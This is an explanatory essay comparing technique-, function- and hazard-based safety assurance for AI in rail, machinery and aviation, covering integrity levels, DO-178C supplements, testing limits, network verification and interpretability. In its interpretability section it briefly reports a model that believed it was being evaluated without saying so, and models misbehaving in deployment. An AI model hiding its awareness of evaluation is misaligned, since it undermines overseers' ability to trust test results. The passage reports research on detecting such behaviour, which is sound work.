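# Should AI Assurance Requirements Attach to the Technique Used or the Function Performed?

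## What can a safety requirement attach to?

Software runs railway signals, aircraft flight controls and factory machines, and a fault in it can kill people. Before such software enters service, its maker usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Laws and technical standards set out which products must be assessed, how thorough the work must be and what counts as proof. Most of these rules date from a time when engineers specified what a program should do and then wrote code to match. Developers now also build safety-related products with artificial intelligence (AI), which may learn its behaviour from data or reason over a store of facts. Governments and standards bodies are writing requirements for AI, and they have to choose whether to attach them to the technique inside a product, the function the product performs, or a particular way in which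 it could cause harm.

### Terms and an example

Assurance consists of the activities and evidence that give justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises makers of large aeroplanes, describes the part of this work that concerns design as planned, systematic steps to show that developers have found and corrected mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs how railways assess the risk of a change, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how often accidents happen with how severe they are. Assurance therefore does not require showing that a system will never hurt anyone.

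A driverless freight train must notice a fallen tree or a stalled car on the track ahead. Detecting the obstacle is the function, meaning what the system does, whatever it consists of. On a train with a driver, the driver performs this function by watching the line. The Commission defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines how a detector for a driverless freight train might be approved. The hazard it analyses is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is there.

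The technique is the way engineers build the system, and they could build this function using several techniques. Programmers could write the rules by hand. Their code might find the rails by their edges in the camera image, mark out the strip the train will pass through, and raise an alarm when something larger than a set size interrupts the expected pattern. In conventional software like this, people specify the behaviour and can trace each piece of code back to the specification.

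Engineers could also use symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit facts and rules. A knowledge base would hold statements such as "a signal post belongs to the railway" and "anything in the train's path that does not belong to the railway is an obstacle". A reasoning engine would apply them to the objects that radar or laser sensors detect.

Or they could train a neural network on labelled pictures of clear and blocked track, without anyone writing down what an obstacle looks like. Software whose behaviour comes from training data is called a learned component. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a related component from safe.trAIn, a research project on a driverless regional train. This network labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it shows track and 0 if it does not. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written mostly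 by engineers at the train maker Alstom, reports that the rail industry does not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as spotting obstacles on the rails.

All three designs have the same function, detecting obstacles, and the same hazard, missing a person on the track. A technique-based requirement applies to a detector because it uses machine learning. A function-based requirement applies to anything that detects obstacles. A hazard-based requirement is derived from what would make missed obstacles rare enough. Designers can also combine techniques in one function, which makes a hybrid system. Gleirscher and colleagues propose running a conventional image-processing channel beside a neural network and raising an alarm as soon as either detects something.

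For the FAA, a failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, such as a camera going dark or a connector breaking. A failure condition is the resulting situation, including its effect on the aircraft and on people, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. Aviation rules grade failure conditions, which play much the same role as hazards in rail rules. The FAA distinguishes both terms from errors, which are mistakes people make in requirements, design or code. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. Software does not wear out, so its dangerous behaviour comes from errors. A detector that cannot tell a grey animal from grey ballast has had this flaw since its release and will show it whenever the same scene recurs. The Commission calls this a systematic failure.

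### Integrity levels

A detector that misses a person is more dangerous than a door that sticks, so regulators use integrity levels, which set the required rigour according to the consequences of failure. Rail and general industry use Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level corresponds to a tolerable hazard rate, which limits how often a function may fail dangerously. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level divides the rate by ten, so SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. They translate SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is roughly the strict end of that band. On the Copenhagen metro, controlling train speed is a SIL 4 function and managing the doors is a SIL 3 function.

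For the freight train's obstacle detector, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper edge of SIL 3, because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They also cite a research project, ATO-RISK, that regards SIL 3 as the strictest level the function could need and describes operating conditions in which a weaker level might be enough. These are researchers' proposals, since the rail standards of the time set no figure for trains without drivers. Two trains with the same function on board can need different levels because the harm differs, but the choice between a neural network and hand-written code does not affect the limit.

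In aviation, failure conditions fall into five classes of severity, each tied to an average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. Each class also corresponds to a Design Assurance Level (DAL), from E up to A. For software, the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA, and the levels and objective counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which supplies software-testing tools.

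| Failure condition | Worst effect on occupants | Probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
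| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

Moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives. The larger change is that the developer must meet 33 of the objectives with independence, up from 21 at level B. Independence means that someone other than the author verifies the work.

Engineers do not measure the probabilities in the software, and for the strictest targets they could not, since 10⁹ hours is more than 100,000 years. The FAA points out that exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers may instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing and finding errors, whose rigour depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. European rail law similarly requires a manufacturer to show that the function meets its numerical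 target and to control systematic failures separately, through safety and quality processes that match the target.

For software, then, an integrity level mostly specifies how much work to do and of what kind. According to AdaCore, a company that sells programming tools to the rail industry, the European rail software standard EN 50128 specifies which techniques and measures developers need at each stage for each SIL. Software with no bearing on safety is graded "Basic Integrity", which is below SIL 1. The standard even rates AI as one of these techniques.

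### Coverage, strictness and evidence

A safety requirement can set coverage (which systems fall under the rules), strictness (how demanding the rules are for a given system) and evidence (what kind of proof an assessor will accept). Each can be based on technique, function or hazard, and the basis need not be the same for all three. For example, someone can consistently hold that a neural network needs its own kind of evidence but should be held to the same level of strictness as hand-written code.

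Under European machinery law, a safety component's function determines whether the law covers it, but the technique it uses can affect how strictly it must be assessed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers safety components, among other products. It defines them as parts, expressly including software, that a company sells separately to fulfil a safety function, meaning one that removes or reduces a risk. A hand-written program therefore qualifies as readily as a learned one. Makers may assess most products themselves, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, but a summary by the European Parliament lists six categories that must go to an outside assessor. One is vehicle servicing lifts, whatever technology moves the lift. Another is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", a category defined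 by both function and technique.

Aviation sets assurance requirements first by function and then by technique. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the severity of a function's failure conditions determines the minimum assurance level. An applicant who uses object-oriented code, model-based development or mathematical proof must also apply a supplement to the main standard, DO-178C, for each technique. The supplements add or change objectives and cannot be used without the main standard.

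The table gives one example for each combination.

| | Technique | Function | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The EU AI Act applies to products that meet its definition of AI | EU machinery law covers software that fulfils a safety function | EU rail law considers the worst credible result of a failure in deciding which changes need a full risk assessment |
| Strictness | Outside assessment for machine-learning safety components | Outside assessment for vehicle servicing lifts | A lower permitted probability for a more severe failure condition in aviation |
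| Evidence | Supplements to DO-178C for particular ways of writing software | In rail, comparison with a proven system that has similar functions and operating conditions | In rail, an explicit estimate of the risk from a hazard |

Few regimes fit a single category. The European Commission's rail regulation sets failure targets by function and harm, but the type of technology determines whether they apply. A function may fail at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour where the failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, and 10⁻⁷ where the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. These targets apply only to electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones. A purely mechanical device is exempt even if its failure would kill the same people, and in a device with both kinds of part, the targets don't cover hazards from the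 mechanical part. A company that proposes a change to the railway must also consider how new the technology is, both to the sector and to the company itself, when it decides whether the change is significant enough for the full risk process. The novelty of the same neural network could therefore count more toward significance for one railway company than for another.

The machinery law contains a rationale for such mixing. A category of product belongs on the strictest list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as that no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements, or that existing methods of risk assessment leave some uncertainty about a new technology. Serious risk is always required, and technique matters because assessors may not yet know how to judge it. On that reasoning, a technique could leave the list once standards for it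 mature, and the law lets the Commission remove categories.

### What depends on the choice

When a requirement attaches to the technique, two products that do the same job can face different assessments. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift truck with an AI system that detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the brake never engages. Suppose two companies sell collision detectors for this truck, one using self-evolving machine learning and the other using hand-written rules. The first company has to pay for an outside assessment and wait for the result, while the second can in most cases assess its own product, although the worker needs the same protection from either detector. This difference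 may seem fair because assessors have less experience of how learned software fails, or unfair because crude hand-written rules may miss more people than a good neural network does.

A law that applies only to AI places no requirements on the hand-written detector, however often it fails. But a law whose scope is defined by function can also leave products out. Ståhl and Romani report that in May 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk products to which the AI Act applies directly, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028. Ståhl and Romani also warn against a narrower legal definition of the function "safety component",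 which could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category.

Rules written for one technique can also exclude a product that uses another. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the European rail standards cannot be used to validate their obstacle detector, because those standards do not consider functions whose behaviour depends on training data. The technique used in the hand-written channel does not raise this problem. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, by engineers at the French aerospace and defence company Thales, reports that some symbolic AI, namely simple rule-based and expert systems, has already passed certification under existing standards, while advanced reasoning engines, with their large knowledge bases and less predictable behaviour, need a new approach. An obstacle detector with twenty rules and one with a reasoning engine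 over a vast ontology would both be called "symbolic", but an assessor could handle only the first with familiar methods.

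## Why would learned software need different evidence from hand-written software?

European rail standards give an assessor methods for a hand-written obstacle detector but not for one whose behaviour depends on training data. The best argument for giving the trained detector its own requirements is that nobody understands a trained network as well as developers understand code they have checked against a specification. That understanding matters because safety-critical software is allowed to fail so rarely that no one can test it for long enough to confirm the failure rate. An assessor who accepted the same evidence for both detectors would therefore have weaker grounds for trusting the network, so the network needs evidence of another kind. This argument concerns only the kind of evidence required, not how strict the requirements should be or which systems they should cover.

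### Traceability and code coverage

Suppose the hand-written detector must raise an alarm when an object wider than 30 centimetres lies between the rails. Engineers turn this requirement into a specification, programmers write code to match, and the developer records which lines implement which requirement. An assessor can use this record to check whether any required function is missing and whether any code was written without a requirement, since such code may do something nobody asked for.

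Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide this work into three checks. The specification must be correct and complete given the requirements, the code must be correct and complete given the specification, and anything in the code that does not come from the requirements must have no unacceptable effect. In their example, a project installs a whole library to get a few trigonometric functions, so someone has to show that the rest of the library has no unacceptable effect.

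Developers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. They write tests from the requirements, then look for lines that never ran. Such a line may point to a requirement that nobody tested, a requirement that nobody wrote down, or code the product does not need. Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another. Measuring coverage is still useful because programmers write separate code for separate situations, such as a branch for tunnels, so code that never ran can show which situation the tests missed.

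A neural network runs on a short, ordinary program. It multiplies the pixel values by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as setting negative values to zero, and repeats this layer by layer. Developers can trace and test this program like any other, but it performs the same steps whatever the picture shows. One photograph of an empty track can make every line run, which gives full code coverage without testing a single obstacle. The detector's behaviour comes from the weights, often millions or billions of them, which are set by training. No single weight implements a requirement about cows or fallen trees, so an assessor cannot look for weights that serve no requirement, as one would look for unused parts of a library. Counting which artificial neurons the tests activate does not link the tests to requirements either, because nobody specified what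 each neuron is for.

### How long a test would have to run

A developer could instead try to show that the detector is safe just by running it for long enough without a failure. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on λ is the failure rate that would have given the test only a 5% chance of that result. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / t, or about 3/t. The table applies this bound to three targets.

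| Permitted failures per hour | Example | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Loosest rate for SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Proposed limit for a freight train's obstacle detector | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failure condition in aviation | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

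Two papers from 1993 established this problem for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

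*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how likely a program is to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion of the program, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t + t₀), so the chance that it lasts as long again is only 50%. Reaching a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure would therefore take a billion failure-free hours of running, or about 114,000 years. Estimates of the testing needed differ because they are based on different targets and degrees of confidence, but none of these tests is feasible.

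Fixing the bugs that tests reveal does not shorten the wait enough. In an earlier experiment on six programs, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to each program's data and extended it to the required reliability. Even if the trend held, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

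Simulation helps to some extent. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back after two decades and found that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. A billion simulated hours would provide little evidence about an obstacle detector if the simulated cows did not look like real ones.

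This arithmetic comes from work on conventional programs and applies to any software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4 but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The limits of testing are therefore no reason to treat learned software differently. Testing is also much more useful at lower integrity levels. A railway with 100 trains could gather the 300,000 hours needed for the loosest SIL 1 rate in about four months, whatever technique the detector used. The tests would still have to be a fair sample of real operation, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider demanding even for a failure probability of one in a thousand. Even so, the case for separate evidence is weaker for a SIL 1 function than for a SIL 4 one.

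### What knowledge of the design adds

Conventional assurance reduces the amount of testing needed by starting from some confidence in the design. Suppose engineers have examined a program and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that n hours of testing without failure then make another 10n hours without failure likely. The developer can also start with a claim that covers only the first year of service. If the few systems in use that year will run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough to support that claim, and each year's experience then supports the next year's operation.

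Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its design deals with them. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples and cannot follow its internal operation in detail. In the 2025 revision of their report, they recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and having simpler components guard them, which they call the dependability perspective. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training and examination, as in the learning assurance that aviation authorities are drafting. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems need both, since a guard for a self-driving car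 may itself need machine learning to detect the road.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that a good development process could justify the 95% confidence even for conventional software. If a company has used a method on n projects and all n products reached the required reliability, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would still leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. In 2011 they reported that there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work, and that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the finished product.

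Part of the confidence in conventional software comes from professional judgement, so the comparison is less one-sided than it first appears. But regulators have used conventional assurance methods to certify airliners full of software for decades, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the aircraft's safety record justifies the practice. Learned components have no comparable record in the most critical functions, which is enough to justify asking for different evidence, even if nobody can say exactly how much the conventional evidence proves.

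### Symbolic AI and very large programs

If lack of understanding is the problem, it matters which techniques people can understand. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that standard verification methods mostly suit software based on symbolic AI but do not suit machine learning, because the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a "black box" whose internal structure resists analysis.

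An assessor can check a reasoning engine as ordinary code and read its rules one at a time, but rules that are sensible individually can fail in combination. For example, the symbolic detector has one rule that signal posts belong to the railway and another that anything foreign to the railway in the train's path is an obstacle. If a storm blows a signal post across the track, the engine correctly concludes that the post belongs to the railway, so neither rule makes it an obstacle. An assessor has 190 pairs to consider with 20 rules and almost 50 million with 10,000, before looking at combinations of three or more.

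Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in the expert systems of the 1980s, where individually reasonable rules could be inconsistent or incomplete as a set. They think this contributed to those systems' decline and that modern symbolic AI poses largely the same challenge. Even a flawless proof procedure gives wrong answers from wrong premises. Sound reasoning can also take too long, as when a detector identifies a fallen tree only after the train has hit it. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, count a planning program as successful only if it produces and carries out a response before its deadline. They point out that such a program may fail because of how AI planning works, as well as because of bugs.

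Ladkin's contrast therefore holds for small rule sets with predictable running times but is doubtful for large ones, where the Thales engineers see a need for a new approach.

Large conventional programs are also hard to understand. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that safety-related software ranges from nuclear protection systems that could consist of a few lines of code to vast distributed air traffic control systems. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many serious failures arise from unexpected interactions among components that each meet their own requirements. Their examples of system failures include the CrowdStrike outage and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS. An assessor can trace every line of a large program to a requirement and still not foresee how the whole program will behave.

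Developers of conventional software can separate the safety-critical part from everything else and keep it small enough to analyse. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, argues that mathematical verification is tractable only if engineers design a system to suit it. In a network that recognises objects, the safety-critical part is the recognition itself, and nobody knows how to reduce that to a few hundred lines that a person can check. So the difference between the techniques is real, but it comes partly from what people use them for.

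*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) separates these two sources of difficulty. Some safety problems come from the task and, in their view, do not depend on the AI technique used. For example, no one can list every object that might appear on a railway line or a road, so no one can write a complete specification of an obstacle. Other problems come from the technique, such as a deep neural network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Rueß and Burton add that learning methods differ, and that a linear regression model is easier to explain or predict than a deep network, though its accuracy may be very different. Bloomfield and Rushby see less variety and expect other machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines, to pose similar challenges.

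Traceability shows that code matches its specification, but not that the specification is adequate for real conditions. If the specification for the hand-written detector describes obstacles only by size, the code may follow it perfectly and still ignore a child. Hand-written and learned detectors therefore both need evidence that they cope with the variety of real obstacles. A requirement for that evidence could attach to the function of detecting obstacles, which weakens the case for technique-based evidence in this respect.

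### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Engineers can prove some facts about a network without understanding why it works. They start by specifying a property, which combines a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, a typical property is local robustness, which means that no picture within a small pixel-by-pixel distance of a given photograph receives a different label. A common type of tool calculates bounds on what each layer can produce from the permitted inputs. If the bounds on the last layer rule out a violation, the property holds. If they are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, but the cases can multiply until the tool runs out of time.

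Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Eleven teams had submitted tools by July 2026, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition posed 3,618 problems on 553 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem, in contrast to the successful work on traditionally designed systems.

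The method suits small networks with inputs that have a clear meaning. One set of problems comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each of its networks has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers can write down what the network should advise over a range of distances and speeds, and a proof then covers every combination in that range, which testing could not do. For a component like this, a proof could be stronger evidence than the test results for many hand-written programs.

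Images are much harder. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. A proof of local robustness for such a network covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. Robustness may also be the wrong property to prove. A network that reports a clear track for a photograph of a cow on the track, and for every slight variation of that photograph, is robust but wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby object more generally that assessors want accurate perception, which robustness does not guarantee. They also found that guaranteed robustness had so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car. Proving accuracy would require a mathematical definition of "obstacle" in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

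Some researchers accept weaker guarantees so that they can verify larger networks. Ladner and colleagues describe one tool, NNV, that offers a statistical method alongside its exact ones. The statistical method works better on large networks and inputs but gives only a probability that the property holds. Other researchers verify a network together with the machine it controls, for example to show that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

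A proof also depends on the tool and on the mathematical description of the network. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, which suggests that the organisers take false proofs seriously. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers about the same network could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules removed most of this problem, though the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to proofs about conventional programs, noting that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

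### What interpretability can show

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. If it succeeded completely, assessors could examine a network's mechanisms much as they now review the design of hand-written software, and the case for requiring different evidence for learned software would be much weaker.

Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to fully understand neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into components and describing how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because models have misbehaved in real use, and investigators want to know what was going on inside them at the time. Models have also become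 better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the written text catches less. Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems.

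*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic method that trains one language model to describe a target model's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct that state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these descriptions with independent methods. Lindsey does not yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

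These results concern language models far larger than a typical obstacle detector, so a fuller account of a small network might still be possible. They do support Bloomfield and Rushby's view that researchers lack the understanding that strong assurance requires. An investigator can use a description of a model's internal state to find a fault or explain an accident. But to approve the train's detector using such descriptions, an assessor would have to know that no internal state leads it to report a clear track when someone is standing there, and descriptions of only the states researchers have examined cannot establish that.

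## How did avionics standards admit object-oriented code, models and formal proof?

Aviation authorities have already had to decide what evidence to accept for software built in unfamiliar ways. By the early 2000s, engineers were drawing software as models, organising code into objects and proving parts of programs correct. DO-178B, the standard at the time, contained little guidance on these techniques. Its successor, DO-178C, kept one set of objectives for all airborne software and added a supplement for each technique.

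### How DO-178C works

RTCA, a US non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE write the standard together. A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems first sets the software's level. The level determines how many objectives apply, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). Neither the level nor the number of objectives depends on how developers write the software.

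Joyce (2011) points out in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that DO-178B is not a safety standard, since it deals with whether developers have implemented the requirements correctly and robustly. The safety requirements come from an earlier assessment. If that assessment misses a hazard, a program can meet every objective in DO-178B and still be dangerous.

The objectives cover the software's development from requirements to finished program. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes the sequence. Developers refine the system requirements into high-level requirements for the software as a whole, then into low-level requirements for each component. Programmers turn these into source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, which the aircraft's computer runs. Testers run the object code in conditions that represent the real computer, so their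 tests can also reveal compiler errors.

An objective states what the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C also describes activities for meeting each objective, but *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that applicants may use others if they can show that they have met the objective. Developers can also organise their work as they like. Umer compared a traditional project, which finished each stage before starting the next, with one that used Scrum, a method of building software in short cycles. The Scrum project met the level A objectives with 76% less effort per requirement and less than half the defect density, though a comparison of two projects cannot rule out other causes.

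Some objectives do prescribe a method, such as code coverage, which becomes more demanding as the level rises. Suppose a program deploys reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, tests must run every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. At level B, tests must also make every decision come out both ways, so a second test is needed in which reverse thrust stays off. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a third test. Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a Boeing presentation, objects that DO-178B leaves applicants no alternative to MC/DC because it lists it as an objective rather than as one means of compliance.

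### Three techniques that DO-178B did not fit

In model-based development, engineers describe what the software should do in a precise notation, usually a diagram, and tools can generate code from it. Aviation companies were doing this before DO-178B appeared in 1992. But DO-178B included no special guidance on models, and people did not apply its objectives to them consistently, according to the official rationale for the later supplement, reprinted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1053 Use of Supplements Clarifications* (2020). A diagram of control logic might count as a high-level requirement, because it describes what the software should do, or as a low-level one, because a tool can turn it directly into code. The developer has to meet different objectives in each case.

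Object-oriented programs group data and operations into classes. A programmer can derive a subclass from a parent class and replace some of the parent's operations. Other code can then call an operation such as "adjust the speed" without specifying the subclass, and the program selects the right version as it runs. This makes software easier to extend. But AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* explains that it also conflicts with the requirement to demonstrate critical properties before the program runs, because a reviewer cannot always tell from the source code which version a call will run. Research for the FAA also found that DO-178B gave no measurable criterion for an objective on testing how components interact.

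Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. DO-178B mentioned them as an alternative method, but Joyce, who worked on the later guidance, notes that applicants had to do all the work of convincing the authority. Many of its objectives referred explicitly to testing, so it was unclear which ones a proof could satisfy. Airbus got credit for formal methods in certifying the A380, though Joyce reports that persuading the authorities was apparently not easy.

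Authorities therefore handled these techniques project by project, through documents such as the certification review items that EASA uses to record its conditions. Negotiating the evidence this way carried a known risk. Elliott recalls that under DO-178A, the 1985 version, entire projects failed because authorities and applicants disagreed, and that authorities in different regions differed widely. The project-by-project approach has also continued beyond DO-178B. EASA's 2017 guidance lets a company keep its DO-178B processes for new software, but if those processes involve models, object-oriented code or formal proofs, EASA must already have accepted them on an earlier certified project. A newcomer has no such project, so it must use DO-178C.

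### A stable core with supplements

In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to revise DO-178B. Its directives were to keep the approach based on objectives and the objectives independent of technology. According to Pothon, people thought DO-178B struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so they wanted to update it "without raising the bar". AdaCore reports that the committee discussed requiring safety cases, in which the applicant argues from evidence that the product is safe, but decided to change as little as possible.

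The core standard's objectives changed little. DO-178C raised the number at level A from 66 to 71, and none of the five additions is about models, object-oriented code or formal proof. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), two cover files of settings that developers can load separately from the program, one covers object code that does not trace directly to the source code, and two come from changes to quality assurance.

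The committee covered models in one supplement, DO-331, object-oriented code in another, DO-332, and formal methods in a third, DO-333. Pothon explains that expanding the core text to cover them all would have been impractical, and that committees can write further supplements without changing the core or the existing ones.

Software tools got a separate document, DO-330, which has its own full set of objectives and can also be used in other industries. The evidence a tool needs depends on the level of the airborne software and on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that could insert an error into the software needs more evidence than a tool that could only fail to detect one.

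Agreement on the supplements was slow. The group for object-oriented code started from a handbook that the FAA, NASA, Boeing and others had worked on from 2000 to 2005. Elliott reports that members disagreed so much over revising it that the group made little progress for two years. New members then abandoned the handbook, and three compiler specialists rebuilt the guidance around type theory, the study of which values and operations a piece of code may use.

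### Coverage of a model

When a tool generates code from a model, the problems that code coverage helps to find can already be present in the model. DO-331 therefore provides for coverage analysis of the model. Developers exercise the model with cases based on the requirements it came from, then look for features of the model that no case reached, such as a transition from one state to another.

Suppose the model of an aircraft's speed controller has states for climb, cruise and aborted landing, and no test case triggers the transition from cruise to aborted landing. The testers may have forgotten a case, the requirements may omit this situation, or the designer may have drawn a transition that should not exist. An unexecuted line of hand-written code has the same three possible explanations.

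*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes a workflow in which developers simulate the model with a set of test cases, then reuse those cases to measure coverage of the generated code. EASA limits how much simulation can replace reviews and analyses. An applicant must identify each review objective that simulation will help to meet and justify in detail how it does so. Reviews and analyses must cover whatever simulation does not.

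### Subclasses that stand in for their parents

LDRA, a supplier of testing tools, notes that DO-332 adds two objectives. One concerns memory that a program requests and releases while it runs. The other is to "verify that all type substitutions are safe", which means that an object of a subclass must work wherever the program expects an object of its parent class. This rule is known as the Liskov substitution principle.

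Elliott gives an example of what can go wrong. A parent class for speed controllers has an operation that changes the speed by a given amount, and other code relies on the speed being above zero after a positive change. A programmer writes a subclass that takes a target speed and manages the speed by itself. The inherited operation has no purpose in the subclass, so the programmer leaves it empty. Another part of the program still calls it, then divides the remaining distance by the speed to work out the remaining time. The speed is still zero, so the program stops with an error.

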